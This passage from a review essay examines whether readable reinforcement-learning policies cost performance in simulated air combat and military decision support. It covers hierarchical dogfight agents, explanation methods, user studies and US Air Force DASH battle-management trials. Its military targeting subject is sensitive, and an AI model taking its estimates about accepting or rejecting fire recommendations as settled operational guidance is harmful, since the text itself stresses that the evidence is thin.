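A commander with three possible targets could ignore the third, so its best possible policy is at least as good as that of a commander with two. Its lower win rate must therefore come mostly from training, where the longer list made good tactics harder to find. Going from one target to two raised the win rate, perhaps because always attacking the nearest aircraft rules out some useful tactics. The best list length depends on both effects, and a developer can find it only by testing. PHANG-MAN's versions with three lower policies mostly did better than those with two, although Lockheed Martin's team changed other things at the same time.

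Selmonaj and colleagues also compared the hierarchy with what they call standard reinforcement learning, and the hierarchy did better. However, the standard agent was trained with a different reward and without the curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult opponents used to train the hierarchy's fight policy. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the hierarchy from the effects of these other differences.

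In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) had teams of F-16s and A-4 Skyhawks fight with cannon in JSBSim, a three-dimensional simulator. The commander chose between attacking, defending and manoeuvring into a good position ("engage"). The researchers also trained a flat agent, a single network that steers the aircraft directly.

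| Size of fight | Hierarchy wins | Hierarchy loses | Flat agent wins | Flat agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | 90% | 7% | 0% | 98% |
| 5 against 5 | 87% | 9% | 0% | 95% |
| 10 against 10 | 83% | 11% | 0% | 94% |

The flat agent won nothing at any team size, and it had slightly fewer losses in the larger fights. The table therefore doesn't show that, as teams grow, flat agents break down or a hierarchy becomes more useful.

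The comparison does not isolate the effect of the hierarchy. The six lower policies trained through four levels, for up to 100 hours per policy, before the commander trained at all. The flat agent had no such preparation and had to learn to fly while fighting opponents that already could, although it could see the whole battle. Its score of zero mainly shows that it never learned the task. The hierarchy probably explains part of the gap by making the search easier, but the flat agent's lack of a curriculum could also explain part of it, and no experiment tested these factors separately.

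The hierarchy's own win rate is more informative, because its opponents used the same kinds of trained controller but chose between them at random, attacking 70 per cent of the time, engaging 20 per cent and defending 10 per cent. The hierarchy won 90 per cent of the time and lost 7 per cent, so its advantage came largely from choosing tactics at the right moments. Its commander's overall mix was similar to the opponents', at 76, 20 and 4 per cent, so a chart of those frequencies would explain very little of its success.

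### What the names of tactics leave hidden

A familiar name such as "attack" doesn't make the network that chose the action easier to interpret, and the same is true of scripted tactics in wargames. Han and colleagues' agent uses a neural network at the upper level and hand-written control laws at the lower level, so an engineer can check exactly how it climbs but not why it decided to climb. In PHANG-MAN and the Swiss agents, both levels are neural networks.

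A neural tactic is named for the behaviour its developers rewarded, but it can produce other behaviour. In the two-dimensional simulator, Selmonaj and colleagues noticed that aircraft using the fight policy sometimes fled, for example when their own side greatly outnumbered the enemy. Aircraft using the escape policy could also open fire. An officer who approved "fight" might therefore see the aircraft leave the battle.

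The lower level can also be fragile in ways that an officer couldn't see from a display of the policies the upper level selects. Pope and colleagues found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about a millionth between graphics processors. Over thousands of steps, those differences sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team fixed this by rounding the numbers.

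The speed of an agent's decisions also affects how well people can review them. PHANG-MAN's selector can make 3,000 choices in a five-minute fight, far too many for anyone to review as they happen. Han and colleagues' agent makes one choice a second, which is easier to follow but still leaves little time to object.

The opacity of the controllers may matter less in decision support, because a pilot could fly the recommended manoeuvre instead. But the published win rates would then no longer apply, because each upper level learned which tactics work when a particular controller carries them out, and a pilot told to "engage" might fly quite differently. For example, an upper level trained with aggressive controllers could give poor advice to a cautious squadron.

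### Splitting the reward by goal

Reward decomposition makes an agent's reasons easier to see without limiting what it can do. The developers split the reward into parts that correspond to separate goals, and the agent learns a value estimate for each one. The estimates add up to the total value of an action:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Here Q_c(s, a) is the expected return from goal c if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The agent picks the action with the highest total across all goals. Suppose a fighter has three goals: aiming at the opponent, staying out of the opponent's aim, and keeping a good firing distance.

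| Action | Aim | Safety | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn towards the opponent | 6 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Climb | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 |

The agent turns, but the decision is close. In the table, turning has better estimates than climbing for the shot and the distance, but a worse one for safety. An officer who gives safety one and a half times as much weight as the agent does would get totals of 9.5 for turning and 10.5 for climbing, and might overrule the agent. These totals are only a rough guide, because the estimates assume that the agent keeps its original priorities for the rest of the fight.

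The sum is correct only if all the estimates are based on the same future actions. If the aim estimate were based on the aircraft continuing to chase and the safety estimate on it running away, no single flight path could achieve their total. During training, the program therefore updates every estimate using the next action with the highest total.

Saulières classes an application to close air combat among methods that make the task's reward, rather than the agent's policy, understandable. The reward estimates come from neural networks, so an officer learns what reward the agent predicts but not why, and the prediction may be wrong.

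The method can still expose faults. In a two-dimensional dogfight with goals like those in the example, an agent gave nearly the same estimates to every action, even to speeding up and turning so that it would end up in front of its opponent. The agent did not seem to distinguish good moves from bad ones there, which its chosen action alone would not have revealed. The estimates also jumped between similar-looking moments, which made them hard to follow during a fight. Averages over larger regions, such as all positions behind the opponent, are steadier but hide exceptions.

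Reward decomposition does not, in principle, reduce performance, since the agent can still learn any policy. But developers may simplify the task to keep the explanation clear. In this dogfight, they reduced three dimensions to two and limited the agent to nine actions. They did not train an agent on the full task for comparison, so the experiment demonstrates an explanation but does not measure how much the simplifications reduced performance.

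### Heat maps and altered scenarios

Other explanations are post-hoc, so they don't reduce the agent's return. *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025) presents a heat map of the average reward, over 1,000 episodes, for the actions the agent chose and for the alternatives it could have taken. When the agent chose to shoot, for example, the reward for shooting was higher than for the alternatives.

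The map supports comparisons between actions taken in the same situations, but it can mislead when the situations differ. The paper suggests that slowing down is a less favourable action because the agent earned lower rewards when it did so. But a pilot may brake mainly when an enemy is close behind. Suppose braking earns 2 points in that situation and every alternative earns 1, while shooting earns 8 when the agent has a clear shot. Braking then has a low average because the situation is bad, even though it is the best choice there.

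Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to an action. For example, it might attribute 60 per cent of an attack decision to the enemy's distance and 40 per cent to its speed. These estimates can be unreliable when inputs contain overlapping information. If the network also receives the time until the aircraft meet, different methods may assign different shares to distance, speed and time, even though the agent's behaviour is the same.

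In a counterfactual test, an analyst changes part of a scenario and checks whether the agent's action changes. The test is most convincing when the altered situation could really occur. If the analyst halves the enemy's distance but forgets to change the time until the aircraft meet, the network receives a contradictory state that never appeared in training, and its response means little. Changing the opponent's rules and running the whole fight again avoids this problem. Han and colleagues' test without self-protection worked this way, and it revealed more about the agent's dependence on one weakness than their replays of successful fights did.

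In *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025) review methods for explaining the behavior of teams of agents and adapt several to simulated air combat. They hope the explanations will support planning and help train military personnel. Experiments with people would be needed to determine whether such explanations help them make better decisions.

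### From dogfights to wargames

Wargames would be a more natural setting for decision support, because a commander has time to read a recommendation before acting on it, but there is less evidence about the trade-off there. Goecks and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with a doctrinal program in OpSim. Their comparison can show whether learning improves on human-written rules, but not how well a readable learned policy would have performed. Liu and colleagues come closer to measuring the trade-off with their copied policies for small StarCraft II battles.

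Scripted tactics play the same role in a wargame as named manoeuvres do in a dogfight. Goodman and colleagues reported faster learning with scripted tactics, which is consistent with the Swiss results for short and long lists of targets. The Swiss group has also connected its three-dimensional agents to VR-Forces, a simulation tool that armed forces use, which could eventually let pilots fly against the agents. It ran its experiments in its own simulator because that was much faster.

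One older result suggests that a strong combat agent doesn't have to be a neural network. Pope and colleagues mention an agent built from genetic fuzzy trees that beat a US Air Force weapons school graduate in AFSIM, the Air Force's simulation framework. Fuzzy trees consist of if-then rules whose conditions can be partly true, and a genetic algorithm improves them by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best. People can read the individual rules, although a large set may still be hard to understand. The agent fought in a different simulator from PHANG-MAN and Heron Systems' agent, so its victory doesn't show which of the three would beat the others. A match between them under the same rules would test the trade-off more directly than any of the fights described here.

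## Experiments with people who use or watch the agent

The combat agents fought alone, so their win rates don't reflect an officer's decisions to accept or reject recommendations. Researchers seldom test with people whether a more readable agent leads to better decisions. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, of which only 16 included a user study. In the experiments below, people watched an agent, played alongside one, or judged when to take over from it. None of these experiments had people accept or reject a reinforcement learning agent's advice over a series of decisions, so the evidence on decision support is indirect.

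### Liking, trusting, understanding and deciding

An explanation can affect how much an officer likes, trusts and understands the agent, and how well he decides. It may improve some of these without improving the others. An officer may like a clear display and follow the agent more readily because of it, yet be unable to predict what the agent would recommend if a second missile appeared. Another may understand the agent perfectly but decide no better, because the explanation took a minute to read and he had only ten seconds to decide.

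Questionnaires can measure liking and trust, but measuring understanding or decisions requires a task with right and wrong answers. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that researchers often call an explanation successful based on questionnaires alone. They propose several objective measures for explanations used in debugging (checking an agent before use or investigating a fault afterwards) and teaming (working with the agent).

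| Use | What to measure | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Whether people can predict the agent's next action | Reveals little about long plans, and may be easy to guess |
| Debugging | Whether they can pick the agent's overall goal from a list | Researchers must train several agents with different rewards |
| Debugging | Whether they can pick its next sub-goal | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
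| Debugging | Whether they know what change in the situation would change the action | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |
| Teaming | The score on the task | A team can score well without any explanation |
| Teaming | How often person and agent get in each other's way | Hard to measure |
| Both | Time taken | Very noisy |

Predicting the next action is a poor test for decision support, because the officer already sees the recommended action. The task score comes closest to measuring team performance. Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a condition with no explanation, to test whether people do just as well without explanations. They would also keep the questionnaires, both because opinions may affect whether people adopt a system and to check whether people's beliefs match their results.

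The two did not match in an experiment by Towers and colleagues, who trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, hunting ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. One hundred people recruited online saw explanations of the agents' decisions and chose which of the four goals each agent had, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

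| Explanation | Correct answers | Participants' rating of their own understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Heat map of the parts of the screen that most affected the action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

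Participants thought they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but they did barely better than guessing with it. When they were "very confident" of an answer based on the sentence, they were right only 21 per cent of the time. They rated the reward forecast lowest but did second best with it. With the heat map, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals, and people most often thought the agent that was trying to die was eating dots. Each participant answered only four questions per explanation, and several said the instructions or the explanations had confused them, so the exact percentages matter less than the mismatch between ratings and results.

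### Watching the agent

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, measured how well people could describe an agent and predict what it would do. In a laboratory, 124 people with no training in AI watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent chose which of four parts of the map its tank would attack. One group saw only the game. A second also saw saliency maps, which highlight the inputs that most affected the agent's estimates. A third saw the game with reward bars, which split the predicted score by goal, as in the dogfight example, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars.

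Participants predicted the agent's target, then saw its choice and their group's explanation. At the end they wrote a description of how the agent made decisions, which the researchers scored. The group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the group that saw no explanation. Groups that saw only one of the two did not score significantly higher than the group that saw none. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored significantly higher than people who had not, while the advantage of seeing saliency maps was only marginal (p = 0.086).

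The reward bars also exposed a fault. The agent had learned to predict heavy penalties for hitting its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy, because it had sometimes attacked friendly units at random during training. An officer would want to know this about any agent that recommends targets. Only eight participants mentioned the fault, all of whom had seen the reward bars, while dozens of others who had seen the bars did not mention it.

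Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. Accuracy depended mostly on the situation, and no group improved over time. At three decision points, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with none was the most accurate. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while one with both tried to weigh the tank's health, the target's allegiance and the target's health, and predicted incorrectly. Participants had eight minutes for most decisions, but the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

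Participants in this test saw each explanation after making their prediction, so it could help only if they applied what they learned to a later decision. In decision support, an officer would see the explanation together with the recommendation it concerns.

Some explanations do improve prediction. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes a method for teams of agents that shows which conditions for a task are certain and which are uncertain. Participants each used both this method and an older one, and correctly answered more questions about the team's behaviour with the new one. This comparison does not show that the new explanation was better than none.

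*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gain in understanding. A world model is a network that predicts how the surroundings will change after an action. The researchers trained a second one to run backwards and generate a picture of what the surroundings should have looked like for the agent to choose the correct action. Their 70 participants watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee properly in four scenes, after the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot. All participants then had to identify the cause of the failure from 16 possible answers.

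People with the generated pictures were right 64.9 per cent of the time, compared with 26.5 per cent for people without them. Those with the pictures also reported a lower workload and took about as long per scene (3.55 minutes against 3.68). However, the task was unusually well suited to the explanation. The researchers had deliberately trained each robot in a single fixed layout, so a picture of what the robot needed would tend to show that layout, and participants could look for how the scene differed from it. Participants also knew from the start that something had gone wrong. Even so, when the missing object was not essential to the recipe, only 27 per cent found the cause with the pictures and 3 per cent without.

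The group with pictures also reported more trust, despite having watched the robot perform badly four times. Some of that may have been trust in the explanations rather than in the robot, since at least one questionnaire item referred to "the tool". The distinction matters for an officer because a good explanation of a faulty agent should make him trust the agent less.

### Working alongside the agent

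An explanation that helps someone watching a recording may distract someone who is busy. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, a study partly funded by the US Air Force, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested both situations in the building game Minecraft. An agent fetched and crafted materials while a person built a house. Depending on the condition, the screen showed nothing about the agent's policy, a short status phrase naming its current choice, or the policy's full decision tree with the active branch highlighted.

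In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display and answered questions every two minutes. The questions covered three levels of situational awareness: perceiving what is happening, understanding why, and projecting what will happen next. The displays made no difference to perception. The phrase and the tree both improved understanding, and the tree also improved projection.

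In the second experiment, the researchers timed 30 other people as they built the house with the agent, once with each display. They classed 13 participants as novices and 17 as experts, based on how fast each had built the house alone. Novices finished significantly faster with the status phrase than with either the tree or no explanation, and the tree gave them no such benefit over no explanation. Experts took longer when they had an explanation, and longer still when the display included the agent's estimate of what they were doing as well as its own policy.

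The tree therefore helped people who were watching understand the agent best, but it did not make people who were building any faster. Participants rated the agent with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the agent with no explanation, whether or not the tree had slowed them down. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts already had a fair idea of what the agent would do, so reading the display took more attention than it was worth. This may also apply to an experienced officer in a fast engagement, though less to one comparing plans the day before.

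The Minecraft results are limited because the groups of novices and experts were small, and the "novices" had all played for at least 20 hours. The researchers also wrote the agent's policy by hand, as trees with four leaves, and adjusted it to be cooperative. The experiment therefore tested the effect of showing people a readable policy, but could not measure how much performance an agent would lose if trained to have one.

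*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) used a learned policy instead. Its 38 participants played Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver as many soups as possible. The agent had the same kind of hierarchy as the air combat agents, and its upper level picked from 12 sub-tasks, such as collecting an onion. Fourteen participants got no explanation, 14 read short messages about the chosen sub-task, and 10 heard the same messages.

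Over four rounds, participants without explanations averaged 125 points and those with explanations averaged 114, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Scores rose faster with explanations, by 9.3 points a round compared with 4.6 without them, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.087). If the averages and trends are both accurate, the group with explanations started about 18 points behind and finished about 4 behind, so its faster improvement may have been mostly catching up. The sample could reliably detect only large effects, and most participants were experienced gamers, so a moderate benefit or harm remains possible.

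The only clear effect was on participants' bond with the agent, which they rated on a seven-point scale. Those who heard the messages rated it 3.23, compared with 4.26 for those who read them and 4.65 for those who got none. Fernandes and Sardinha suspect that a spoken message sounds like a promise. The agent selected its sub-task again at every step, so it could announce one task and then do another, as one participant in the text group noticed. Others in that group overlooked the messages. Voice quality varied between browsers, which may explain part of the effect. In Minecraft, however, people preferred the agent with explanations, perhaps because its hand-written policy behaved more predictably.

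The same problem could arise with the combat hierarchies. A display that accurately reported every choice by PHANG-MAN's upper level might make the agent look erratic.

### A readable policy against a neural one

*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports the only experiment here that gave people a learned tree policy and a neural policy as partners. It also used Overcooked, with 50 participants in five groups of ten. Everyone played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In one, a barrier forced the cooks to pass ingredients to each other. In the other, they could work separately but could earn more by cooperating to make mixed soups.

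| Group | Agent's policy | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tree | The participant saw and could edit the tree |
| 2 | Tree | The agent retrained itself, and the participant saw the new tree |
| 3 | Tree | The participant saw the tree |
| 4 | Same tree as group 3 | The participant did not see the tree |
| 5 | Neural network | The participant saw nothing of the policy |

In simulation, before anyone played, the neural policy scored 403 against the tree's 315 in the kitchen with the barrier, and 295 against 171 in the other kitchen. The researchers had trained the network with a varied set of partners and the tree with only one, so the gap may partly reflect the training method. In teams with people, the neural policy's group did significantly better than all four tree groups in the kitchen with the barrier, and better than all but the editing group in the other.

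Groups 3 and 4 provide the cleanest test of whether readability helps, because they played with the same policy and differed only in whether they could see it. Seeing the tree did not measurably improve the score. The tree's length can't explain this, since the two trees had only two and three leaves after pruning. With ten people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

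In the second kitchen, participants who could edit the tree improved their scores over the four rounds and outscored those who could only see it. Editing brought no significant improvement in the kitchen with the barrier. People who already knew decision trees improved more in the second kitchen, and opinions of the editing screen varied widely. An officer would therefore probably need training to benefit. Paleja and colleagues note that their setting differs from decision support because the person and the agent act at the same time.

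### Workload

Several of these studies used NASA-TLX, the workload questionnaire that Wan and colleagues used for behaviour trees, with mixed results. Workload fell in the coffee experiment, where the pictures nearly gave away the answer. In the 2026 Overcooked study, it was about the same with written messages, spoken messages and no messages. The Minecraft study does not list workload among the ratings that differed significantly between displays, although the experts became slower. An explanation can apparently slow people down without making them feel that they are working harder, so developers should measure time as well as perceived effort.

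Anderson and colleagues found the clearest signs of overload when they timed their participants. At every decision point, seeing both saliency maps and reward bars delayed people by more than the sum of the delays from each explanation alone. Combining two useful displays may therefore slow an officer down more than we would expect from testing each one separately.

### Knowing when to overrule the agent

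Over-reliance means accepting bad recommendations. An explanation that only makes people more suspicious reduces over-reliance, but it also makes them reject more good recommendations. Better decisions depend on telling good recommendations from bad ones.

Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, come closest to testing this ability. In their model, an agent acts on its own, and a person may take over at any step for a fixed period, which incurs a penalty. The person needs to know in advance where the agent is weak, since there may be no time to read an explanation during the task. The researchers therefore show the person a few recorded episodes as a summary of the agent's behaviour. A summary of average behaviour may be a poor choice, because it can include things the agent does often that give nobody a reason to take over,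 such as a self-driving car changing lanes needlessly on an empty road.

One experiment tested summaries of an agent's behavior using a simulated car that drove well in three lanes but badly in the leftmost one, where it only accelerated or only braked. An algorithm scored possible summaries by how well a program trained on them could predict the car's actions in other situations. Participants saw five episodes from either a high-scoring or a low-scoring summary. They then looked at pairs of paused scenes and chose the one in which they would take over. Those who saw high-scoring summaries chose better (160 participants, p = 0.02).

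The result suggests that people can learn where an agent is likely to fail, but the test was easier than an officer's job. In the questions that counted toward the result, one of the two scenes always needed a takeover, whereas an officer does not know whether anything is wrong. The experiment also had no group that saw no summary. In a pilot study, people who had seen a collision tended to associate the agent with collisions regardless of its speed or lane changes. A vivid example of failure could therefore make an officer reject sound advice.

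Menkes and colleagues also point out that, in earlier experiments, explaining a system's recommendations did not always help people use them better. One response is to train explanations on the decisions people make, as *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does for a language model. People who received the model's explanations decided correctly an estimated 63.7 per cent of the time, over 8 per cent better than with explanations from other training methods. The method has not yet shown the same benefit for explanations of a reinforcement learning policy.

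### How many more errors must the officer catch?

A simple model shows how much a readable agent must improve the officer's judgement to make up for being less accurate. Let p be the chance that the agent's recommendation is right, s the chance that the operator accepts a right recommendation, and r the chance that he rejects a wrong one. After a rejection, he chooses well with probability h. Then

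$$\text{Team success} = p\,s + \big[p(1-s) + (1-p)\,r\big]\,h$$

The first term covers correct recommendations that the operator accepts. The square brackets contain all the recommendations he rejects, correct or not, and h is the share of those cases that he still gets right.

Suppose s is 0.95 and h is 0.6. An opaque agent is right 90 per cent of the time, and the operator catches 20 per cent of its errors. Out of 1,000 recommendations, he accepts 855 of the 900 right ones. He rejects the other 45, along with 20 of the 100 wrong ones, and chooses well in 39 of those 65 cases. The team therefore gets 894 decisions right, a success rate of 0.894.

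The readable agent is right in 860 of 1,000 recommendations. The operator accepts 817 of these and rejects 43. To reach 894 good decisions, he needs 77 more from the cases where he rejects the agent's recommendation. That takes about 128 rejections, so he must reject 85 of the 140 wrong recommendations, which makes r about 0.61. To make up for a loss of four percentage points in the agent's accuracy, the operator must therefore catch errors at three times the previous rate.

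The answer depends heavily on the other numbers. Each row of the table changes one of them.

| Change to the example | r needed with the readable agent |
|---|---|
| None | 0.61 |
| The readable agent is right 89% of the time | 0.33 |
| The operator chooses well after 90% of rejections, with either agent | 0.46 |
| The operator chooses well after 30% of rejections, with either agent | Impossible |
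| The operator chooses well after 80% of rejections, with the readable agent only | 0.38 |
| The operator accepts only 90% of the readable agent's right recommendations | 0.81 |

Spotting errors helps little if the operator has no better idea. Becoming more suspicious in general also does harm, as the last row shows.

As with the officer in the earlier example, accepting every recommendation from the opaque agent would be slightly better on average than checking, at 90 per cent against 89.4 per cent. With the readable agent, r would have to reach 0.68 to beat that. But the model gives all errors equal weight, and one wrong recommendation to fire on an airliner would be worse than many missed drones. If explanations help officers catch the most serious errors in particular, a smaller r could be enough.

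No experiment described here measured r, so whether it could rise from 0.20 to 0.61 is a matter of judgement. The coffee experiment found a gain of almost that size, from 26.5 to 64.9 per cent, but participants were identifying the cause of a failure they already knew about. The driving experiment tested whether people could recognise a bad situation, but it only compared better summaries with worse ones. Most of the other results suggest smaller gains. People performed close to chance with three of the four explanations in the Ms. Pac-Man study, and seeing a tree with two or three leaves did not measurably help the cooks. A defence ministry would therefore need direct evidence before giving up four points of accuracy in the hope of tripling the share of errors that officers catch. A loss of one point would be easier to justify, and a readable policy that matched the neural one would need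 no gain in r, provided its display did not distract the officer.

Readability may help more before the agent is in use. With r at 0.20, each percentage point added to the readable agent's accuracy raises team success by about 0.86 points, while each point added to r raises it by about 0.08. A reviewer who corrects a fault in the policy, as Kohler and colleagues did when their submarine neglected its divers, improves every later recommendation that the fault would have spoiled. An officer who spots the same fault during an engagement corrects only that decision and has to notice the fault again next time.

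## Trials of military decision support

Military trials could show directly whether officers decide better with a policy they can read. None of the public trials described here compared a readable policy with an opaque one, and none is known to have used reinforcement learning. But they do show what armed forces choose to measure and how much time a person has to check a recommendation.

### One algorithm behind four displays

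In a Dutch experiment, eight people, none of them military planners, chose landing zones with help from a rule-based algorithm. The researchers built four interfaces, each giving the user more information and control than the one before. Participants chose correctly more often as information and control increased, but the fourth interface brought little gain over the third.

This design tests the display, not the policy, as an invented example shows. The rules give each zone points for flat ground, space and distance from the enemy, and recommend the zone with the highest total. The lowest level might show only the recommended zone, and a higher one might add the points, but the rules are the same at both levels. Measuring how much performance is lost by making an algorithm readable requires two policies, and this experiment had only one, so it could not measure that loss.

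The trials suggest that a better display can help people use a given algorithm. This is more encouraging than the Overcooked experiment, in which seeing the agent's decision tree made no measurable difference. Players in that experiment saw the tree between rounds and had to remember it while they played, whereas someone choosing a landing zone can presumably consult the display while deciding.

Information and control increased together, so it is unclear which helped. If users could change the algorithm's settings, they may have received better advice rather than understood the same advice better. The small gain at the fourth level could mean that its extra features weren't worth reading or that participants were already choosing about as well as they could, but eight people are too few to tell. Trained planners might gain less, since they would already know some of what a display explains.

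### Speed and validity in the DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run a larger series of experiments, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in Las Vegas. In each two-week event, several companies and a team of military programmers write software for part of the work of battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during combat. The battle managers then try the software in a simulated fight. The Air Force keeps the companies anonymous and has not disclosed which methods their tools use. A May 2026 event called MASH combined tools for three tasks that earlier events had tested separately.

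| Event | Task for the software | Published result on speed | Published result on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Find the possible and permitted actions | Teams with software decided seven times faster | Three times as many valid solutions; software errors on par with human ones |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Recommendations 16 times faster | Errors on par with human ones; one tool about 70% valid |
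| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generate whole courses of action | Up to 90% faster | Best tool 97% valid, people 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks | Five or six taskings in the time of one, by one captain's account | None |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and generate courses of action | None | None |

All these figures come from the Air Force or its officers. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025), by Deb Henley, who works in public affairs for an Air Force wing, gives those for the first event. The DASH 2 results appear in the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) and in remarks by Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the series, in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Henley's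 *Human-machine teaming in battle management* is the official account of DASH 3. The releases give neither the number of operators nor the spread of their results.

Later announcements contain fewer numbers. The captain's estimate for MASH comes from Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund described only "initial trends" on speed because the analysis was still under way. A photo caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* dates the latest DASH to July 2026. According to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the Air Force measured runs with and without the companies' software as they happened, but the release omits the measurements.

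The gains in speed are probably real, although their exact size is uncertain. In DASH 1, the battle managers always worked without the software first and then with it on a similar scenario, so practice may have helped them. The MASH captain likewise compared his team with its own performance a week earlier. But practice could hardly explain a sevenfold gain. In DASH 3, people took about 19 minutes to produce a course of action and the software took less than one, a reduction of about 95 per cent. The official figure of "up to 90 per cent" presumably comes from a different comparison.

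The DASH 3 figures for quality need more caution. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund explained that the organisers had deliberately set problems outside the operators' normal training. In one problem, the operators had an hour to protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship. One of them was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both the people and the software received about 20 pages of briefing, but the people forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure.

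The company with the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. That preparation would also have helped a readable policy. The 97 per cent figure is the best tool's score, whereas the 48 per cent figure covers all the human plans. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores, so nobody outside it can compare an average tool with an average crew.

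These results don't show how much performance is lost by making a policy interpretable, because the best tool could have been a set of hand-written rules, a search program or a language model. If it was a set of rules, a readable policy performed best.

The Air Force also did not report any test of explanations. In DASH 1, developers could choose the format and interface of their tools, so the displays could differ as well as the software. DefenseScoop reports that the DASH 2 tools often gave reasons for their rankings, which made battle managers more confident. But no one has published a comparison of the same tool with and without its reasons. Air Force researchers collected data on performance, workload and teamwork at DASH 2, but the Department of War gave only a general summary of their findings, with no figures and no mention of whether operators understood the tools.

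MASH came closer to a design that could measure the trade-off because its organisers used one interface for every company's software, whereas the Dutch experiment kept the algorithm and changed the interface. Testing a readable and an opaque tool with the same interface would reveal differences between their policies, provided the screen had room to show the readable tool's rules.

### How much an officer can check

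In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes for one problem and more than 16 hours for all of them. In practice, the officer would look at only the top few, so the decision would depend on how the software ranked the solutions. If 70 per cent of the 300 were valid, 90 would be invalid, and the published figures do not show how many invalid solutions were near the top. An officer would learn more from a readable ranking rule, which applies to all 300 solutions, than from a separate explanation of each one.

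Faster software leaves more time to check its plans. If a plan takes one minute instead of 19, an officer can spend ten minutes examining it and still finish eight minutes sooner. Whether the officer should spend that time depends on how good the software's plans are compared with the officer's own.

At face value, the DASH 3 figures imply that an officer who received 1,000 recommendations and accepted them all would have 970 valid plans. A second officer might reject all 30 invalid recommendations but also 50 valid ones by mistake. He would replace those 80 with his own plans, of which 48 per cent, or about 38, would be valid. With the 920 he accepted, he would have 958 valid plans, 12 fewer than the first officer, even though he caught every invalid recommendation.

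The result changes if the software and the officer are each right 70 per cent of the time, which is closer to the DASH 2 figures. Accepting everything then gives 700 valid plans. An officer who catches only 60 of the 300 invalid plans and mistakenly rejects 50 valid ones keeps 650 valid plans and replaces 110. About 77 of his replacements are valid, for a total of 727. A tool that helped him catch more errors would raise that total, and could be worth some loss of accuracy.

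Experienced crews working on familiar problems would probably do better than 48 per cent, so the second calculation may be closer to ordinary operations. Both calculations, like the earlier model of team success, weight all errors equally. Checking could therefore still be worthwhile in the first case if it stopped the most dangerous plans.

### Delegating to a medic with similar priorities

Counting valid plans is less useful when a decision has no right answer, as often happens in triage, where medics decide whom to treat first. DARPA's In the Moment programme studies such decisions. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, says the programme aims to develop algorithms for battlefield triage that share key decision-making attributes with trusted humans. One attribute is "merit focus", which covers whether a medic would treat the victim of an attack before an injured attacker.

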